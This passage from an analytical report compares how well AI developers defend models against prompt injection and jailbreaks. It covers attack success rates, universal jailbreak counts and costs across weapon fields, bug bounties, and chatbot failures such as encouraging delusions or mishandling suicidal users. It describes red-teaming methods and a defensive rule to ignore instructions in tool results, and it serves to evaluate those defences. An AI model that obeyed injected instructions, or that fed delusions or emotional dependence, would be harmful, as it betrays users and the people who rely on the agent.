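| Computer use, with extended thinking | Opus 4.6: 17.8% | Mythos Preview: 0.4% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8: 2.1% | Fable 5: 0.4% |

Attack success fell by a factor of about 118 for browser agents without added safeguards, 41 for computer-use agents and 5 for coding agents. Taken alone, these figures support the attention explanation, since browser and computer-use agents had public benchmarks and coding agents didn't. But the coding comparison starts with a later model, after much of the improvement may already have happened. The browser and computer-use rates may also be in different units, since the computer-use figures count single attempts, while the browser figures are shares of 148 cases that may each have involved several. Mythos is also a different class of model from Opus, so the drops don't show what one more round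 of safety training achieves.

Progress continued after April, though not steadily. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, but its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests were between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting injection in all three settings.

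Defenses for connected apps, such as a user's email, calendar or company files, are harder to assess. The contents page of Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 lists separate injection results for coding, computer use and browser use, but not for connected apps, though the card may cover them under another heading, such as its bug bounty. Without a separate rate, customers can't tell whether these defenses improved as much as those for the browser. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks had the highest overall success rate in the setting closest to connected apps, ordinary software tools.

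### A public attack in unfamiliar tasks

A developer could also score well on a public benchmark by training on its tasks. Reflection AI's tests partly check for this. The company put the same published injection message in tasks based on two benchmarks, AgentDojo from 2024 and AgentDyn from 2026. A model that had learned only AgentDojo's tasks should do worse on the newer ones.

| Model | Attack success, AgentDojo tasks | Attack success, AgentDyn tasks |
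|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 45.4% |

Among these seven models, only Muse Glimmer did much worse on the newer tasks. The other six had mostly similar resistance on both the older and newer tasks. But the wording of the attack stayed the same, so the strongest models may have learned to recognise that message without becoming robust to others. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted the attack completely, while V4 Flash had not. This could be due to a patch for that specific attack or a general improvement.

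Neither explanation of success is needed for GPT-OSS-120B and Inkling 1T, because a well-known attack still worked on them in about a third of cases or more. A short written policy telling the agent to ignore instructions in tool results cut the attack's success rate against Inkling on the AgentDojo tasks from 43.4% to 1.1%, so the developers had an easy partial defence available.

### Researchers or customers?

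Developers may have worked on prompt injection because customers won't trust an agent that a stranger can hijack. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with agents. Many businesses were therefore exposed to the problem, but the survey doesn't show that they demanded a solution.

The strong results for coding fit this commercial explanation, because companies were selling coding agents widely before injection benchmarks covered them. The difference between injection and deliberate misuse also fits. Both have a similar number of public benchmarks (five and four in Li and colleagues' count), but Anthropic reports more progress on injection in its recent cards. It found that Sonnet 5 had improved especially at resisting injection. On malicious coding requests, Sonnet 5 refused more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless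 work. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, according to Anthropic. However, refusal rates may have had less room to rise, and the benchmark count leaves out competitions, which drew far more attacks.

Google doesn't fit the commercial explanation well. It also sells its models to businesses, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the later competition, with attacks succeeding 16.2% of the time in computer use. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favours the newer model, because the selection included attacks chosen because they had worked on the older one. Commercial pressure may have taken longer to have an effect at Google, or the company may have put other priorities first.

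Research and commerce are also hard to separate because AI companies pay for some of the research. Anthropic proposed the later competition, and several developers helped sponsor or design it. Their commercial concerns could therefore have led to both the public attention and the stronger defences. Outsiders still contributed thousands of working attacks on the companies' models that the companies did not have.

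Most of those attacks never became public. Gray Swan gave participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to the UK and US government institutes. It published 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen, chosen because they had failed against every closed model. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 were much more widely effective, with success rates of 44% to 81% across the other models. A developer that relied on the published set would not have seen them.

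## Does the severity of a harm explain the defences better than public attention does?

If developers prioritise the most severe harms, their models should be harder to misuse for weapons that could kill many people than for fraud or harassment, regardless of how many attacks researchers publish on each.

### Five hours for biology, ten minutes for other harms

In a December 2025 talk, Davies said that experts at the UK AI Security Institute had needed about five hours to jailbreak one unnamed model for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

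Both times are for the same model, so differences between companies or in general ability can't explain the gap. Published research doesn't explain it well either, because the public lists mostly cover everyday harms. JailbreakBench divides its requests into ten categories, such as fraud, harassment and privacy, and none is specifically about biological weapons. One of HarmBench's seven categories covers chemical and biological weapons and drugs. A developer that took its priorities from these lists would have had little reason to make its biology defences take thirty times longer to break.

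The UK AI Security Institute attributes the difference partly to targeted investment, as some guard models screen for only one category of harm. The institute also points out that categories with few legitimate uses are easier to defend. Blocking requests for help with spreading a virus affects almost no legitimate users, but blocking every request involving deception would hinder novelists and fraud investigators. This second reason concerns over-refusal rather than severity, though the two are hard to separate because the most serious requests also tend to have the fewest legitimate uses.

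Severity doesn't explain the institute's other comparisons. Recent models from two companies took about 30 minutes to break in one case and five hours in the other, although both tests were about biological misuse. The institute attributes the difference mainly to effort. Open-weight models were also quick to break, and they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems, according to the summary of Davies's talk. The obvious explanation is that they are technically harder to protect, since attackers can strip the safeguards from their own copies.

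Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". The clock stops at the first success, so luck affects the result, though it is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference. A team that already knows a suitable attack will also finish sooner, as in the institute's ten-minute and seven-hour tests. The testers are specialists, and novices would probably need far longer. A bigger limitation is that one time can't describe a whole category, because the institute found that models answered some malicious requests within a category directly, with no jailbreak.

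### How biology became a priority

Several large developers have written frameworks that require them to add stronger safeguards when a model's capabilities cross a threshold. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose skills are the main obstacle to developing a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 had crossed the first threshold but not the second. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.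 Neither company's threshold depends on how many jailbreaks outsiders have published, so safeguards can be in place before any jailbreaks are published.

The thresholds leave room for judgement. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's November 2026 model falls short of CB-2 but wants to know what test result would have crossed it. Anthropic also sometimes changes the rules. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Public pressure could in principle influence decisions like these, but it would be pressure about dangerous capabilities rather than particular jailbreaks.

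OpenAI's framework also sets a threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 covers cybersecurity in a separate chapter from the tests for the company's scaling policy, yet Anthropic's cyber safeguards are among its strictest. A developer can evidently decide that a harm is grave without setting a formal threshold for it.

### What Anthropic blocks now

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with the same priorities. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable's guard models block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing exploits. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. Organisations doing legitimate work in these fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable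 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Pogorelec mentions no such arrangement for fraud, harassment or illegal drugs.

Anthropic has also been loosening these filters. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and the company considers the safeguards just as robust. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology after Anthropic greatly reduced its biology blocks in August. Anthropic seems to decide where to build a filter based on the severity of the harm, and to consider the burden on legitimate users when deciding how strict to make it.

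The extra protection comes largely from the filters rather than the model's own refusals. Anthropic tested the model behind Fable 5.1 without filters or standing instructions. In long conversations about biological weapons, it did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It also did worse on surveillance and violent extremism. Anthropic reports that standing instructions and the usual production safeguards reduced these problems. But if severity decided what safety training covered, biological weapons should have been one of the last subjects to get worse. Perhaps Anthropic tolerates weaker refusals where it has a strong filter.

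### One set of jailbreaks in five fields

In July 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit, ran the same jailbreaks against four companies' models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The tests covered cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive. The researchers combined 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 expert-designed ones. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one field. The last column is the estimated cost of finding one by random search. The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results.

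| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random | Universal, out of 500 by experts | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

All four companies could have studied the same public techniques, and all five fields involve grave harms, so neither attention nor severity explains why two models resisted the attacks and two didn't. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show that those models are secure, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. An attack of that kind succeeded in 5.0% of Franco's attempts against Fable 5.

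The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 is more informative. Ten of the experts' jailbreaks were universal for biology on the older model, and none were on the newer one. In the other four fields, the number stayed about the same or rose. If xAI had patched the techniques, the techniques should have become less effective in every field. xAI appears to have protected biology in particular, which fits prioritising one kind of harm better than responding to published attacks.

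Severity alone doesn't explain why xAI would limit its defences to biology, since chemical and nuclear weapons can also kill large numbers of people. Developers may believe that advice from an AI model makes more difference in biology than in, say, nuclear weapons, which need materials that few people can get.

Public attention still seems to affect which exact attack wordings developers block. Timm and colleagues mostly rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have patched the widely shared versions. This is only the expectation of experienced attackers, but it fits the evidence that old shared jailbreaks work less well than newer methods. A developer could patch famous prompts on every subject and still reserve its strongest filters for biology.

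### Do bounties draw researchers to biology?

Some bug bounties pay only for jailbreaks on the subjects that developers already worry about most. For GPT-5, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields such as weapons and cybersecurity. Both companies' frameworks had singled out weapons before these bounties, so the money gave outsiders a reason to follow the developers' existing priorities.

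This would be reverse causation if those outsiders then published their attacks, but participants in OpenAI's programme had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so most of what they found stayed private. Bounties probably take skilled attackers away from other subjects without adding much to the published research on biology. They may also have made biology safeguards stronger, since the company learns of each successful attack. In that case, outsiders contributed to the defence on a subject the developer had chosen.

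Public testers can follow developers' priorities without being paid to. Timm and colleagues say their tests include the two areas where developers have worked hardest on safeguards, biological weapons and cyberattacks. They reason that defences that fail there are probably weak elsewhere too. As more testers choose areas this way, counts of public research will increasingly match developers' priorities, whether the research or the priorities came first.

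### A harm without an attacker

A chatbot can harm distressed or young users even when nobody is trying to bypass its safeguards. It may agree with a delusion, encourage someone to depend on it, or respond badly to suicidal thoughts. Jailbreak researchers have mostly neglected these harms because their test lists consist of requests from people who want to do something wrong.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
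| October 2024 | A mother in Florida sues the companion service Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son |
| June 2025 | *The New York Times* reports on people whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 and says it is working on better tests for mental and emotional distress |
| 26 August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sue OpenAI |
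| 11 September 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies, including OpenAI, to provide information about chatbots' effects on children |
| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes results for the update and makes two new tests standard |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes its first dedicated tests for users under 18 |

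OpenAI announced this work 19 days before the Raine lawsuit, so that lawsuit can't have started it. The lawsuit may still have made OpenAI's work faster or broader. The first lawsuit against Character.AI and the newspaper reports did come before the announcement.

One new test covers unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and the other covers conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or delusions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of the default model on these and older tests. The table converts the scores into failure rates, the share of test conversations in which the model broke OpenAI's policy.

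| Test | August | October | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 49.3% | 2.4% | −95% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions (new) | 72.7% | 7.4% | −90% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 9.4% | 4.1% | −56% |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | −47% |
| Self-harm, user wants instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | −44% |
| Non-violent crime | 28.0% | 20.0% | −29% |
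| Violent crime | 21.8% | 16.6% | −24% |
| Threatening harassment | 34.7% | 29.4% | −15% |
| Threatening hate | 22.0% | 20.9% | −5% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | +12% |

Failures on psychosis, mania and delusions fell by 65.3 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points for threatening harassment. The same company made both changes in the same seven weeks, so a general improvement in its models can't explain the difference. Severity doesn't explain the order of the improvements well either, because emotional reliance improved most, although helping someone commit a violent crime is usually graver.

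The largest improvements are probably exaggerated. OpenAI built all these tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. Some of those failures would have been due to chance, so a new model that was no better would still have avoided a few of them. This exaggeration should be greatest on the two new tests, because OpenAI had designed the older ones around earlier models. OpenAI also trained the October model using the same detailed descriptions of good and bad responses that it used to measure the results.

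Clinicians found a smaller but still large improvement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists recruited by the company compared more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o on severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These figures use an older model for comparison, so they don't measure the same change as the table. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

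OpenAI kept working on the problem and reported in a 2026 update that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine lawsuit but took about a year to publish its tests for under-18s.

Progress on the same harms looks less steady at Anthropic. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without standing instructions, Mythos 5 responded appropriately in 54% of these conversations when they were long, Opus 5 in 69% and Fable 5.1 in 60%. The margins of error are between 9 and 14 points, so these figures don't establish a trend. Lawsuits and news reports about chatbots evidently didn't lead to the same rapid progress at every developer, though they could have worried all of them.

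### Did courts and newspapers act as red-teamers?

The Raine family's complaint and the newspaper reports resembled a published jailbreak in one respect. They gave the public concrete examples of a named developer's model failing. The complaint quoted the teenager's conversations with ChatGPT at length, and the reports described specific exchanges.

But a jailbreak paper usually gives a developer new information, whereas OpenAI already had these conversations on its servers and could have looked for them before anyone sued. It estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Lawsuits and newspaper coverage mainly made the problem riskier to ignore, because OpenAI could face damages, lost trust and regulation.

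Severity can explain which harms OpenAI chose to address, but not why it acted in 2025. Suicide is a grave harm, and OpenAI already had tests for self-harm before it added the new ones. OpenAI says it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental health emergencies with intense and serious symptoms. But ChatGPT had been available since November 2022, and people with these conditions had presumably been using it from the start. Still, ChatGPT had many more users by 2025, and GPT-4o's tendency to agree with people may have made the problem worse, so OpenAI might have acted that year even without public attention.

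OpenAI's two October publications mention neither the lawsuits nor the news reports. This omission is little evidence either way, because a company that is being sued has good reason not to credit the lawsuit with making its product safer. The best evidence for outside pressure is therefore the timing and how much more the model improved in these areas than in others. That evidence is suggestive but weaker than a documented decision would be.

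### Harassment and fraud

Harassment and fraud are useful comparisons because they are common and damaging. Developers' frameworks don't set thresholds for them, and neither had a lawsuit as prominent as the Raine case. Threatening harassment had the highest failure rate of any older category in OpenAI's August results, and it improved by only 15%. Fraud has no separate score but would presumably count as non-violent crime, where one in five difficult test conversations still went wrong in October.

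Public researchers have studied these harms. There are many datasets of toxic language, and the standard jailbreak lists include requests for help with scams. If public attention explains the defences, they should therefore be fairly strong, at least against familiar attacks. OpenAI's tests of known jailbreaks, which used a method from StrongREJECT, give some support for that. The October model avoided unsafe answers 95.7% of the time on non-violent crime and 98.1% of the time on a group of prompts about abuse, disinformation and hate. It did much worse on difficult conversations without a jailbreak, at 80.0% for non-violent crime and 70.6% for threatening harassment.

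Training on well-known jailbreaks could explain those figures, but so could the way OpenAI chose the two sets. It picked the difficult conversations because earlier models had failed on them, and took the jailbreaks from public sources whether or not they had worked on its models. The scores would probably differ even if public jailbreak research had no influence on OpenAI's training.

The risk of over-refusal may also slow progress on harassment. People ask for help with angry letters, insults for fictional characters and replies to bullies, and a model that refused all of these would be annoying to use. Developers don't neglect such harms entirely, and OpenAI later reported safer handling of fraud by agents using GPT-6 Astra. But weaker defences against an everyday harm don't seem to delay a release. Anthropic, for example, released two models in September 2026 that it knew did slightly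 worse than before on questions about illegal drugs.

### Where the explanations predict the same thing

Severity better explains why a single model has stronger defences against biological harms than against everyday ones. Public attention better explains why a famous prompt stops working while a new version of the same trick still works. Neither explains why some companies' models are much easier to break than others'.

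Severity and public attention can't be separated as explanations in cybersecurity. The weakness that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 could have led to serious harm, and it had already led to export controls. A company would have hurried to fix it whether it put grave harms first or responded mainly to outside pressure.

A clearer test needs a severe harm that few outsiders test or a milder one that many do. Radiological and nuclear weapons are close to the first case because they rarely appear on public lists of requests, and none of FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in that field. Harassment is close to the second case, and OpenAI's defences against it were weak. Both results support severity as the better explanation, but the nuclear result could have another cause. Filters and training for chemical and biological weapons may also catch requests about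 nuclear ones, so a developer could have protected that field without making it a priority.
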